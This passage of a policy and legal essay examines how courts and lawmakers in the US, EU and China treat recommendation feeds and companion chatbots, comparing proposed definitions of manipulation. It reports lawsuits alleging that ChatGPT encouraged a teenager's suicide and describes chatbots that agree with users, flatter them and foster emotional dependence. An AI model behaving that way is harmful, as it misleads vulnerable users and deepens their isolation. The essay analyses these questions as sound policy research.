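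On 5 August 2026 Davila refused to suspend the restrictions. The companies had argued that their feeds convey a message, roughly "we think you will find this interesting". Davila replied that a predictive model, not the company, decides what is interesting, and he called the feed "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". The model works from each user's history, without regard to what the videos mean, so the opinion a company's leaders have of cats, for example, has no bearing on who is shown cat videos.

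The companies answered that people design these systems and chose engagement as the goal, but Davila did not think that choosing this goal expresses anything. The companies also argued that personalisation is inseparable from content moderation, which *Moody* protects. He disagreed, because moderation applies written rules that reflect moral judgements, such as a ban on hate speech, and mostly happens before the system personalises what remains.

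This separation is less clear in practice. The simplified formula described earlier adds points for predicted likes and subtracts them for low-quality news and clickbait, so the ranking itself includes some of the company's opinions. A court could still let a state restrict the use of predicted likes while leaving the company free to demote whatever it considers bad.

The companies also argue that the law violates users' First Amendment right to receive information. Davila found that it doesn't, because minors can still search for any video. MediaPost's *Advocacy Groups Blast California Restrictions On Recommendations* describes a brief in which Chamber of Progress, an organisation funded by technology companies, and other groups reply that algorithmic feeds help people find things they don't know exist, which search does poorly. Meta adds that the law would push its feeds towards whatever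 the majority likes and drown out smaller communities, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Press To Halt California Ban On Recommendations*. These objections seem stronger than the claim that a prediction is a message, although the law also lets parents consent to a personalised feed.

Davila's comparison to a mirror was about expression, not influence. A formula can affect people's opinions without expressing one, as the experiment in which people switched on X's algorithm suggests. If the comparison were about influence, it would be awkward for anyone who thinks that feeds change people, because it is hard to see how a feed that only showed the woman her own interests could have turned her against her doctor.

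The companies face a similar difficulty. They invoke Section 230 by saying that the content belongs to other people, and the First Amendment by saying that the selection is their own speech. A court that follows *Anderson* will treat the second claim as a reason to reject the first, although the two are compatible, because a publisher can express itself by choosing other people's work and Congress can decide to protect it from lawsuits.

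Even if Davila is right, a state could not regulate feeds however it liked. A law that required fewer stories about bad doctors would restrict videos based on their content, and courts usually strike such laws down. The Ninth Circuit even blocked the California law's provision on "like" counts. According to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation*, the court considered the provision content-based and thought the state could have encouraged voluntary filters instead. A rule against ranking videos by predicted watch time, whatever their subject, would be easier to defend. It might also slow the gradual changes in the woman's feed without officials deciding what she should believe about medicine.

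Davila's ruling is preliminary, and he acknowledged that further evidence could show that the restrictions are unconstitutional. Later in August he refused to block them while the companies appealed, finding no irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). The companies pursued their appeal in September. California replied in October that personalised feeds are "habit-forming, addictive, and cause an array of harms to children", as MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reported.

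### The suits over chatbots

A chatbot writes its own replies, so its maker will find it harder to argue under Section 230 that someone else created the content. The free speech defence therefore matters more. It came up in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Megan Garcia brought in Florida in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months in intense conversations with chatbots that played fictional characters on Character.AI. Garcia's claims included that the service was defectively designed and that its makers had failed to warn of the danger.

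Character Technologies pointed to its safety features and argued that the First Amendment protects users' right to receive what its chatbots say. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights, but was not yet ready to hold that the chatbots' output was speech. She let the product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of proper age checks, rather than the ideas in the conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

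*Raine v. OpenAI* is closer to the case of the man and his brother. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in California that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and helped him plan his death. They also challenge features that work over many conversations. They allege that OpenAI made the chatbot remember personal details, imitate human empathy and keep agreeing with him, and that this led him to depend on it and withdraw from his family.

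OpenAI denies that it caused his death. It says he had thought about suicide long before he used ChatGPT, the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and he broke the company's terms of use. The first argument resembles Meta's defence against K.G.M., and a court could again ask whether the design contributed substantially to an existing problem. The number of warnings is weaker evidence about the design, because a chatbot can make someone more dependent on it even while repeatedly recommending a helpline.

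The man who fell out with his brother would have a weaker case than either family. His chatbot never told him to do anything dangerous, and American courts seldom award damages for the loss of a brother's company, even when the brother has died. He would do better with a deception claim if the company had advertised its chatbot as an impartial adviser. He could support that claim by showing that the chatbot sides with whichever brother is using it, and he would not have to prove that it ended the relationship.

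## Addictive design and emotional dependence as new legal categories

Lawmakers in several countries have begun to write rules that apply whether or not a feed or chatbot manipulates anyone. Some cover addictive design, meaning features said to cause compulsive or excessive use, such as infinite scroll and autoplay. Others cover emotional dependence, in which someone comes to rely on a chatbot for comfort and company. Regulators can apply these rules without defining manipulation, but they have to decide how much use is too much and when attachment becomes unhealthy.

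In a December 2023 resolution, the European Parliament raised concerns about addictive design, naming endless scrolling, non-stop autoplay, personalised recommendations and notifications that draw people back (DSA Observatory, *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA*, 2026). In autumn 2026 the European Commission put the term into two proposed laws, the EU KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act. It had never before appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text, which create rights and duties (Fernandes and Palumbo, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, 2026). Neither proposal will bind anyone unless the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, adopt it.

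### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November, would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. It would move the directive's substance into a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add new rules for digital services. Four provisions matter most for feeds and chatbots:

- **Article 3(3)** makes continuing to use a service a transactional decision.
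- **Article 5(4)(c)** makes any breach of the new digital rules unfair in itself.
- **Article 10** bans manipulative interfaces.
- **Article 17** deals with addictive features.

Article 10 forbids traders to design or run online interfaces "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or that is otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording comes from the DSA, whose own ban leaves out practices that consumer or privacy law already covers. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 has no such exception and applies to every trader with an online interface, not just to platforms. A chatbot maker would therefore have to comply too. The ban does not mention intention, and a likely effect is enough.

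Article 10 also refers to a blacklist of ten practices that are unfair in all circumstances. They include fake notifications, false claims that stock is running low, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. A regulator would only have to show that a company used one of them. The blacklist works for tricks that anyone can see on a screen, but not for a sequence of videos in which every screen looks ordinary.

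Article 3(3) does more to address cumulative influence, because it would treat a decision to keep using a free app as a transactional decision. The Commission already interprets the current directive this way, but its guidance doesn't bind the courts. Suppose a company turns autoplay off for a random group of users, who then watch for 48 minutes an evening while everyone else watches for 60. Over a year, the difference adds up to 73 hours. Nobody can tell which of a particular viewer's decisions to continue depended on autoplay, but the test would be good evidence that autoplay changes such decisions, and the company could no longer argue that its free app involves no transaction.

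The woman with the video feed could make this argument about her late nights. It would not help her much with her distrust of her doctor, because Article 3(3) extends the law to her decisions about using the app, and distrusting a doctor isn't one. Her decision to stop taking the medicine would be as hard to bring under the new law as under the current directive.

The proposal also revises the test for vulnerable consumers. Besides age and disability, a court could consider a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. A painful break with a brother might be grave enough, but ordinary bad sleep probably would not be, although a tired person may find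 it harder to stop watching.

### Features that encourage compulsive use

*Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Article 17 as covering features "designed, or reasonably foreseen, to encourage compulsive use". *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and certain interactions with AI among the examples. The main duty is to let users switch these features off.

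Because the wording uses "or", a company that only wanted people to enjoy its app would still have to provide the switch if it could reasonably have foreseen compulsive use. English harassment law has a similar standard, based on what someone ought to have known. A company's own research would also count against it, because a firm whose staff have measured compulsive use can hardly call it unforeseeable.

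Under the general test for unfairness, a regulator has to show that a practice materially distorts consumers' decisions, or is likely to. Under Article 5(4)(c), a company's failure to provide the switch would be unfair without any such proof. For some infringements that affect many countries, the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

With autoplay switched off, the woman would have to choose each new video, and might stop at eleven. But she would still be choosing from the same ranking. Ranking by predicted watch time might itself count as a feature that foreseeably encourages compulsive use, but the examples Domínguez de Olazábal mentions are mostly about how an app keeps people going, not how it chooses what to show them.

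It is less clear what the man with the agreeable chatbot could switch off, because a tendency to agree affects everything the chatbot writes and isn't a separate feature like streaks or reminders. Some companies offer a more critical mode, but he would have to suspect that he needed it before turning it on.

### The dispute over the word "addictive"

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a technology think tank, calls addictive design a "made-up category". Patrick Grady, its head of European technology policy, argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that there is no clinical evidence that such design features cause addiction. He adds that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could apply to any engaging medium, including books and television.

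Grady is right about the diagnosis. The World Health Organization recognises a gaming disorder, but not an addiction to social media. The Commission's own research service, the Joint Research Centre, is also fairly cautious. Its *Addictive online design* (2026) refers to "potential problematic uses" of technology and includes gaps in the evidence and points of debate. Using a medical term such as "addiction" in a law gives people a reason to ask for medical proof.

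However, the duty in Article 17 doesn't depend on a diagnosis. A subscription that is hard to cancel can breach consumer law even if nobody is shown to be ill. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues also provides evidence of a more modest problem. It suggests that many people use these apps more than they want to, but it doesn't show how much of the excess comes from autoplay or infinite scroll. Experiments with chronological feeds suggest that ranking keeps people on a platform for longer, but longer use isn't necessarily compulsive.

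Grady's point about books is harder to answer if "excessive" means "a lot". Someone who reads for six hours on a Sunday has not necessarily read too much. A better test would be whether a feature makes people more likely to go past limits they set for themselves, although some thrillers would meet that test too.

An older academic definition deals with books more directly. *Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice*, by Esposito and Ferreira, defines an interface's design as addictive if it uses big data analytics and one or more behavioural traits to make users spend more time on a service. A novelist who ends a chapter on a cliffhanger exploits a behavioural trait, but she doesn't use data about each reader to adjust the next chapter. The definition might well cover a streaming service that tests which countdown keeps people watching, which seems right. It requires no diagnosis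 or finding that anyone's use was excessive. But it may be too broad, since it could also cover a language app that uses data to get people to practise more, unless lawmakers added an exception or a requirement of harm.

The weight of Grady's objection also depends on the proposed remedy. Weak evidence would be a strong reason to hesitate before banning autoplay, but asking a company to add a switch would barely inconvenience its users if autoplay turned out to be harmless.

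### Whether an off switch is enough

Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, thinks the proposal asks too little. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn attention-maximising features off by default for everyone. It rejected this partly because of the effect on business models and on consumers' experience. Yet among people who answered its consultation and supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted such features to stay off until a user turned them on. (They were people who already favoured regulation, so the figure says little about what users in general want.)

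A simple calculation shows how much depends on the default. In the survey by Allcott and colleagues, about 40% of participants wanted to cut their phone use by more than a fifth. Suppose these are the people who would be better off without autoplay, that everyone else would rather have it, and that only a quarter of either group ever changes the setting. Among 1,000 users, the result would be:

| Default | Want less use but have autoplay | Would like autoplay but don't have it |
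|---|---|---|
| On, with an off switch | 300 | 0 |
| Off, with an on switch | 0 | 450 |

More people end up with the wrong setting when autoplay is off by default (450) than when it is on (300). But most of the 450 are only inconvenienced by having to tap the screen, while some of the 300 lose sleep. This favours turning such features off by default if the harm from leaving them on is usually much greater than the inconvenience of having them off. The case would be weaker for personalised ranking, because many people would find a feed without it much worse.

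Domínguez de Olazábal also fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made it hard for people to use their right to refuse. The proposal's blacklist offers some protection, since it covers needlessly complicated ways of refusing and repeated requests to change one's mind. According to Sibony and colleagues, Article 29 also bans any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. A company that hid the switch behind several menus would therefore risk breaking the law. These rules can't help people who never look for the switch because they don't think they need it, which may well include people whose recommendations have changed gradually.

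Domínguez de Olazábal also worries that companies might use the switch as a defence. If a regulator found that a form of infinite scroll manipulates people under Article 10, the company could reply that it had complied with Article 17 by letting users turn it off. She wants the text to make clear that the switch would not excuse manipulation. This seems sensible, since a car maker is still responsible for faulty brakes even if it fits a warning light.

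Sibony and colleagues support much of the proposal but find gaps in its drafting. For example, the Commission could amend the digital part of the blacklist without a new law, but not the rest. They would extend this power to the whole blacklist, since unfair practices change offline too. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, however, the power may already be too broad, because EU treaties let the Commission change only the non-essential parts of a law, and adding an outright ban may be an essential change. A narrower power would be less useful but easier to defend in court.

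### The KIDS Act and dependence on chatbots

The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026, would protect only minors. It would stop children under 15 from opening accounts by themselves on certain social networks and video-sharing platforms. In *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, Galissaire (2026) describes the proposal as another layer on top of the DSA, which already requires platforms to keep minors safe. Galissaire also expects it to overlap with the Digital Fairness Act on problematic design.

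For chatbots, the proposal regulates their relationship with minors instead of relying on the same minimum age. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as human friends to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a YouGov survey of 970 French children and teenagers, in which 14% of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI said they confided in it.

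Article 14 would require companies to avoid features and behaviours that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". It would cover both companion chatbots and general ones if minors can use them. Companies would have to assess the risks before release, and all but small companies would have to keep monitoring them afterwards.

*Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) illustrates the rule's purpose with a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells her it missed her, and promises always to be there. When she feels misunderstood, it invites her to come back and talk. Each message could seem kind, but over several months she may start turning to the chatbot instead of to people. Article 14 is therefore unusually well suited to addressing cumulative influence, because a regulator could object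 to the design without finding a harmful message or a child who has already become dependent.

Companies would have to predict which designs are likely to have this effect, and Roeingh doubts that the proposal gives them a clear enough boundary. A chatbot that comforts a lonely teenager is doing what many people would want, and the same design may affect a ten-year-old and a seventeen-year-old differently. He suggests looking for signs such as the chatbot acting upset when the child leaves, presenting itself as irreplaceable or drawing her away from other people. These are easier to recognise than dependence itself, but all three occur in particular conversations, and a chatbot that is simply warm, patient and always available may show none of them.

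Roeingh also notes that Article 14 doesn't expressly address how companies train their models, although training can produce agreeable, human-like behaviour that nobody designed. This omission may matter less than it seems, because the article refers to a system's behaviour, so a company would be responsible for behaviour that fosters dependence even if nobody designed it. But a company can hardly assess that risk if it tests only whether each new version raises engagement over seven days, as in the published tests of Meta's characters.

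The proposal's clearest rule would, by default, stop a chatbot from using what it learned from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. According to one recital, lasting memory can reinforce harmful patterns of interaction over time. If the man with the chatbot were 16, he would have to start the story of his brother again every night, because the chatbot could not build on what he had told it before.

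Roeingh points out that memory can also protect a child, for instance one who mentioned suicide to the chatbot the evening before. The safety exception is meant for such cases. Removing memory may also not prevent reliance. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, the sycophantic chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations, yet its users became more inclined to ask it for personal advice than users of the neutral one. The rule might still slow the growth of reliance, since a chatbot without memory is less convincing as a friend.

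### Companion chatbots in China, California and New York

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally. The draft goes further than the KIDS Act because it protects adults as well as children and calls for companies to watch for dependence in each user.

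Under the draft, a company may not make it a design goal to replace social contact, control users psychologically or induce dependence. This is one of the few rules anywhere that names a purpose, and a company could try to avoid it by saying its only goal was engagement. But other duties in the draft don't depend on purpose. Companies must assess users' emotions and how dependent they have become, and intervene when users show extreme emotion or addiction. They must remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and must not make it hard to leave a companion service. The draft also bans particular outputs, such as messages that encourage suicide.

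Assessing dependence user by user would suit the man's case better than checking his messages, since his reliance grew over months. But the company would have to analyse his feelings continuously, and it could use what it learned about his attachment to keep him using the chatbot. The KIDS Act largely avoids this danger by restricting what a chatbot may carry over from earlier conversations, but that makes gradual dependence harder to notice. The two-hour reminder would not help him if he talked to the chatbot for forty minutes a night.

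New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. Its definition includes remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. This comes close to describing how dependence develops, but the law's duties are modest. At the start of an interaction, and every three hours if it continues, the company must tell users that the chatbot isn't human. It must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. The state's attorney general can enforce the law without showing that anyone was harmed.

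California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. Companies must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must tell users that they are talking to software if they might reasonably think otherwise. They must also remind users they know are minors to take a break every three hours. Users can sue, but they must show that a violation injured them, so they again face the problem of proving individual causation. Before passing the bill, legislators removed a provision that would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals and other ways of encouraging people to use a chatbot more.

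Another Californian bill, Assembly Bill 1064, dealt more directly with chatbots. It would have kept companion chatbots away from children if the chatbots could foreseeably do any of several things, including putting validation of the user's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety. That criterion is close to a legal definition of sycophancy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025 because he feared it could amount to a ban on children's use of such products. His concern had some basis, since almost any current chatbot can foreseeably agree with someone who is wrong. A rule based on how often a chatbot does this, compared with a feasible alternative, would be easier to meet.

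The laws that did pass rely heavily on reminders, which would do little for the man, since he never thought his chatbot was human.

### Laws on addictive feeds

California and New York each passed a law in 2024 that bars companies from providing "addictive feeds" to minors without a parent's consent. Roughly, both laws define a feed as addictive if it recommends or prioritises other users' posts based on information about the user or the user's device. Neither definition requires that the feed cause addiction, or even that it raise engagement. Exceptions include searches and posts from accounts that the user has asked to see.

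California's restrictions on feeds have so far survived the free speech challenges by NetChoice and the platforms. Until the end of 2026, the restrictions apply only if a company actually knows that a user is a minor. From January 2027, they apply unless the company has reasonably determined that the user is not a minor. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the attorney general completes the rules for applying it.

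The two states' definition is easy to apply, because a regulator only has to find out what information the ranking uses. But that is only loosely related to whether a feed harms people, which is harder to determine. A personalised feed designed to get teenagers to bed by ten would count as addictive, while an endless chronological feed with autoplay would not.

| Rule | Who is protected | Must anyone intend the effect? | Must a particular output be at fault? | Must someone prove harm? |
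|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposed) | Consumers | No | No | No, a likely effect is enough |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 (proposed) | Consumers | No, foreseeable use is enough | No | No |
| KIDS Act, Article 14 (proposed) | Minors | No | No | No, likely dependence is enough |
| China's 2025 draft | Everyone | Only under the rule on design goals | Only under the bans on content | No |
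| New York, AI companions | Everyone | No | No | No |
| California, companion chatbots | Everyone, with extra rules for minors | No | No | Only if a user sues |
| California and New York, feeds | Minors | No | No | No |

The feed laws are the only ones here that directly restrict how a company chooses what to show next. If the woman were 16 and lived in California, the company would need a parent's consent before using her viewing history to move her from videos about bedtime routines to videos about supplements and fasting. She could still search for such videos or follow people who make them. As an adult, she has no such protection in either state, and in Europe the Digital Fairness Act would mainly give her a way to turn off autoplay.

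## Proposed wider definitions and the cases they must get right

Most of the new laws on addictive feeds and emotional dependence avoid defining manipulation. Other proposals would widen the concept, or replace it with a broader duty, to deal with influence that builds up over months. It is easy to write a definition that covers the video feed, but much harder to do so without also covering teachers, novelists and friends.

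### Eight proposals

Two proposals began as suggested changes to the EU's AI Act. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act*, argued that the draft overlooked changes in people's preferences, psychological differences that a system can exploit, and harm to people's time and to their right to an unmanipulated opinion. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, proposed that the Act prohibit AI systems that purposefully and materially manipulate or distort people's preferences. The ban in the final Act still refers only to behaviour, so it could miss a distorted preference that changes someone's behaviour only much later.

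Risto Uuk (2022) of the Future of Life Institute wanted the AI Act's ban to cover any manipulative technique and to include harm to society. His paper, *Manipulation and the AI Act*, lists six marks of manipulation: it influences people non-rationally, uses trickery, applies some pressure, is often hidden, exploits vulnerabilities, and ignores the target's own interests. Uuk doesn't say how many of these marks an influence must have to count as manipulation.

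Other proposals would change consumer law. *Towards Digital Fairness* (Micklitz, Helberger and colleagues, 2024) drafts a rule against exploiting "digital asymmetry" or "digital vulnerability". Asymmetry covers a trader's advantages in knowledge and in control over the choices people see. Vulnerability is a condition that everyone shares online, not only children or people who are ill. Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2022) developed this concept in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy*. Exploiting either would breach professional diligence, the standard of care that EU law expects of traders. The practice would be unfair if it also materially distorted someone's autonomous decision-making in a way likely to cause harm.

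*Breaking the extractive digital business model*, a position paper from European Digital Rights (Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat, 2026), proposes that addictive design be presumed unfair when it removes stopping points, uses emotional profiling to trigger compulsive use, or interferes with limits people have set. The company would then have to prove that its design was fair, necessary and proportionate.

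The duty of loyalty comes from the law on trustees, lawyers and others people have to trust. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, popularised the idea that companies holding people's data should owe them similar duties, as "information fiduciaries". *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, 2022) proposes barring companies from designing tools or processing data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. The duty would arise when a company invites people's trust and controls their data and online experiences, and people expose their vulnerabilities to it, trusting it not to harm them. In written answers to US senators, Hartzog (2023) recommended the same approach for makers of language models. Public Citizen's tracker of state bills, *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, lists a 2025 North Carolina bill under "Duty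 of Loyalty".

In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, Sunstein (2025) proposes a moral right against manipulation in general. He would limit the legal right, at least at first, to the worst practices, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time.

The remaining two rules drop the intention requirement. On Klenk's view, influence is manipulative if it is exerted without regard for whether it shows people reasons. On the other rule, influence is manipulative whenever changing the person raises the system's score in training. Carroll and colleagues do not propose that rule themselves, since they treat incentive as only one of four dimensions of manipulation.

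### How the proposals do on six cases

To compare the definitions, suppose tests have shown that the feed's ranking makes people distrust their doctors on weak evidence, and that people who distrust their doctors watch more. Suppose also that the chatbot's maker knows that agreeing with users brings them back. A good wide definition should then cover the feed and the chatbot, but not the novel, the teacher or the friend. It should cover the language app only once the streak no longer helps the learner.

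Most of the legal proposals apply only to companies or AI systems, so they would exempt the teacher and the friend. That limit is sensible in a law, but it doesn't explain why a friend's agreement differs from a chatbot's. The scores below show whether each case would count as manipulation under the reasoning behind each rule, leaving aside whom the rule covers. They are judgements, and some could reasonably be different.

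| Rule | Video feed | Agreeable chatbot | Gripping novel | Teacher | Language app | Friend | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer wanted | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only later | No | |
| Distorting preferences | Yes | In part | No | Unclear | No | No | 3 |
| At least three of Uuk's six marks | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only later | No | 6 |
| Exploiting asymmetry or vulnerability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only later | No | 6 |
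| Addictive design presumed unfair | Yes | Yes | No | No | From the start | No | 5 |
| Duty of loyalty | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only later | No | 6 |
| Sunstein's legal right | No | No | No | No | No | No | 3 |
| Indifference to reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | From the start | No | 4 |
| Incentive in training | Yes | In part | No | Yes | From the start | No | 3 |

A loose list of marks gets every case right. By a rough count, the feed and the chatbot each have three marks, because their influence is hidden, exploits a weakness and ignores the person's interests. The novel has one, because suspense is not an argument, and the teacher has one, because she applies some pressure. The friend has none. The streak has two in the first month and gains a third once it stops helping the learner.

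But the threshold of three is not in Uuk's paper, and it gives the right answers only because it was chosen to fit these cases. Requiring only two marks would make the streak manipulative from the first day, while requiring four would exclude the feed and the chatbot. Even a threshold of three arguably doesn't count the teenager who nags her parents for a phone, since nagging involves pressure and disregard for the parents' interests but nothing hidden.

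**The teacher** is a hard case for any rule about changing people, because she changes her pupils. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman define a preference as any mental process that "brings about a sense of liking or disliking for something". This definition usefully covers the woman's distrust of her doctor and the man's resentment of his brother, but it also covers a pupil's new love of history. Their rule can exclude the teacher only if she does not "distort" anything, and they don't define "distort".

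*Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) discusses an account that would rule out manipulation and induced addiction but accept self-induced processes such as learning. This is plausible for an adult who signs up for evening classes, but compulsory schooling is harder to call self-induced because pupils don't choose it. The incentive rule does worse, because a teacher whose school rewards good exam results has an incentive to change what her pupils believe, so the rule would count her teaching as manipulation.

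**The chatbot** case shows a different weakness in the rules on preferences and incentives. Training rewards the chatbot for making the man approve of its replies and come back, but not for making him resent his brother, so his resentment is a side effect. The duty of loyalty doesn't have this gap, because it depends on whether the design conflicts with his interests, not on which change was rewarded. He also closely fits the conditions for the duty, since a company invited him to confide and he told its chatbot what troubles him most. The woman never confided in her feed, although her viewing history revealed that she sleeps badly.

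**The language app** is a hard case for European Digital Rights, whose paper lists streaks among the practices to ban outright. That would ban a streak even when it helps someone to practise. The paper also recommends keeping streaks off by default, which would be pointless if every streak were illegal, so the ban is probably aimed at streaks that penalise breaks. An app might comply by counting the total number of days practised, so that someone who missed a day after practising for 41 would stay at 41 instead of dropping to zero.

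**The novel** is a problem for Klenk's view because a cliffhanger keeps people reading whether or not they have good reason to stay up. One could reply that wanting to know what happens is itself a reason to read on. But a company could defend its comedy clips in the same way, so this reply also weakens the case against keeping viewers up late.

**The friend** shows that the word "loyalty" is ambiguous. Richards and Hartzog distinguish between loyalty as obedience, which is how a lawyer follows a client's instructions, and loyalty as promoting someone's best interests. A friend who always takes the man's side is loyal in the everyday sense, but may not be doing what is best for the man. *Dark Patterns as Disloyal Design* (Gunawan, Hartzog and colleagues, 2025) argues that dark patterns are objectionable because they involve wrongful self-dealing. The friend passes that test because he gains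 nothing by agreeing, whereas a friend who agreed in order to get dinner invitations would fail it. The paper also criticises legal definitions for concentrating on single choices and ignoring tiny harms that add up.

Sunstein's legal right not to be manipulated scores poorly because he designed it to be narrow. It would not catch innocent people, but none of his examples resembles a feed that gradually changes someone's opinions. His moral right is broader and could cover such a feed, depending on whether the feed respects people's capacity to deliberate.

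The rule on asymmetry and vulnerability gets every case right, but it relies heavily on the word "exploit", which Micklitz and colleagues don't define, although they define asymmetry and vulnerability in detail. A teacher knows far more than her pupils, and we have to decide whether she exploits this before we can apply the rule. Micklitz and colleagues also give a more concrete test, under which a company breaches its duty if it optimises recommendations solely for its own metrics. But a company could avoid breaching it by adding a small penalty for clickbait, as in the simplified ranking formula described earlier.

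Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in a brief on the Digital Fairness Act, would instead ban design that structurally subjects users to the provider's interests at the expense of their autonomy. This avoids the problem with "solely". But in one place they describe design that "seeks to" do this, which could bring back the intention requirement.

### What shifting the burden of proof would achieve

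Micklitz and colleagues would also make unfair practices easier to prove. Someone who showed that an unfair practice was plausible could ask the court to order the company to provide an explanation and relevant evidence. If the company failed to do so, the court would presume that the practice was unfair. It would also presume that the practice had caused the person's harm, if that kind of harm typically goes with the practice.

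This would help the woman more against a company that kept its test results secret than against one that disclosed them. In the earlier example, where a design raises the risk of harm from 4% to 5%, the company could answer the presumption by using its own figures to show an 80% chance that the design did not cause a given user's harm. If a court accepted this answer, it would have to reject nearly every claim; otherwise, it would make the company pay for every case, including the 400,000 that would have happened anyway.

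A presumption about the design itself is easier to defend. The company chose the formula and holds the records, so it is reasonable to ask it to show that the formula is fair before anyone has identified a victim.

### Whether companies would know what is forbidden

A company should be able to find out what the law requires before it is punished. Sunstein warns that a legal right not to be manipulated carries serious risks of vagueness and overbreadth. The Center for Data Innovation made a similar complaint about the draft AI Act in *EU's AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic* (2022), pointing out that experts don't agree on what "subliminal" means. According to Uuk, Google and Facebook also asked for a clearer definition. Words such as "exploit", "distort" and "best interests" are not much clearer than "subliminal".

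People who want stricter rules also worry about vagueness. *Vague concepts in the EU AI Act will not protect citizens*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that undefined terms lead to misinterpretation and uneven enforcement. It proposes more technical definitions, and would define an informed decision as one that people make with "full understanding of pertinent information, potential outcomes, and available alternatives". Few people have that understanding when they choose a phone contract, let alone a video, so a company could understand the definition perfectly and still have no way to meet it.

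Terms borrowed from science can also leave a definition unclear. The European Parliament's 2023 draft of the AI Act mentioned "personality traits" several times without defining them. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman point out that one well-known model of personality has five dimensions and another has six. They propose protecting a person's whole psychological profile instead, including suggestibility, and advise against a fixed list because it would soon be out of date.

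A better reply is to combine a general duty with specific rules. *A Concrete Proposal for Data Loyalty* (Richards, Hartzog and Francis) offers a model statute with a broad duty of loyalty and narrower, clearly bounded duties. *Legislating Data Loyalty* (Hartzog and Richards, 2022) suggests such duties for personalisation and persuasion, among other things, and notes that the law has used duties of loyalty for hundreds of years. Judges have gradually worked out what loyalty requires of a trustee. They could do the same for companies that run feeds, although the first companies to face such cases would get less guidance than later ones.

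*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) turns the duty into steps engineers could follow. They would study the context, identify whom the system serves, work out those people's best interests, and design for loyalty and care. For the man's chatbot, the difficult step would be working out his interests, because he wants comfort tonight but may also want to have a relationship with his brother next year.

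European Digital Rights proposes two lists to address the same worry. Companies could never use practices on the block list, such as infinite scroll without controls. They could use practices on the grey list if they showed that these were necessary and proportionate. Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat reserve the grey list for practices whose harm comes from "cumulative optimisation, intensity and deployment at scale". This criterion fits cumulative influence unusually well because it focuses on months of adjustment rather than a feature on the screen.

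The grey list includes A/B testing that optimises engagement or spending. Companies would therefore know that they had to justify such tests, but the requirement would also apply to a small shop comparing two button colours. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods* would go further and apply consent standards like those in medical research to experiments that materially alter people's behaviour. Requiring consent for a test of button colours would be excessive. It would be more reasonable to require a written justification from a company that tests ranking formulas on millions of people, especially if the tests continue for months.

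The presumption against repeat offenders would help give companies fair warning. Once an authority had found a company's practice unfair, the law would presume that the company's later use of it was unlawful too. Heavy penalties could be reserved for that later use.

### Whether the word would lose its force

The earlier worry about Klenk's view also applies to other wide definitions. If streaks, cliffhangers and flirting by nurses all count as manipulation, calling a feed manipulative may no longer imply that anything is wrong with it.

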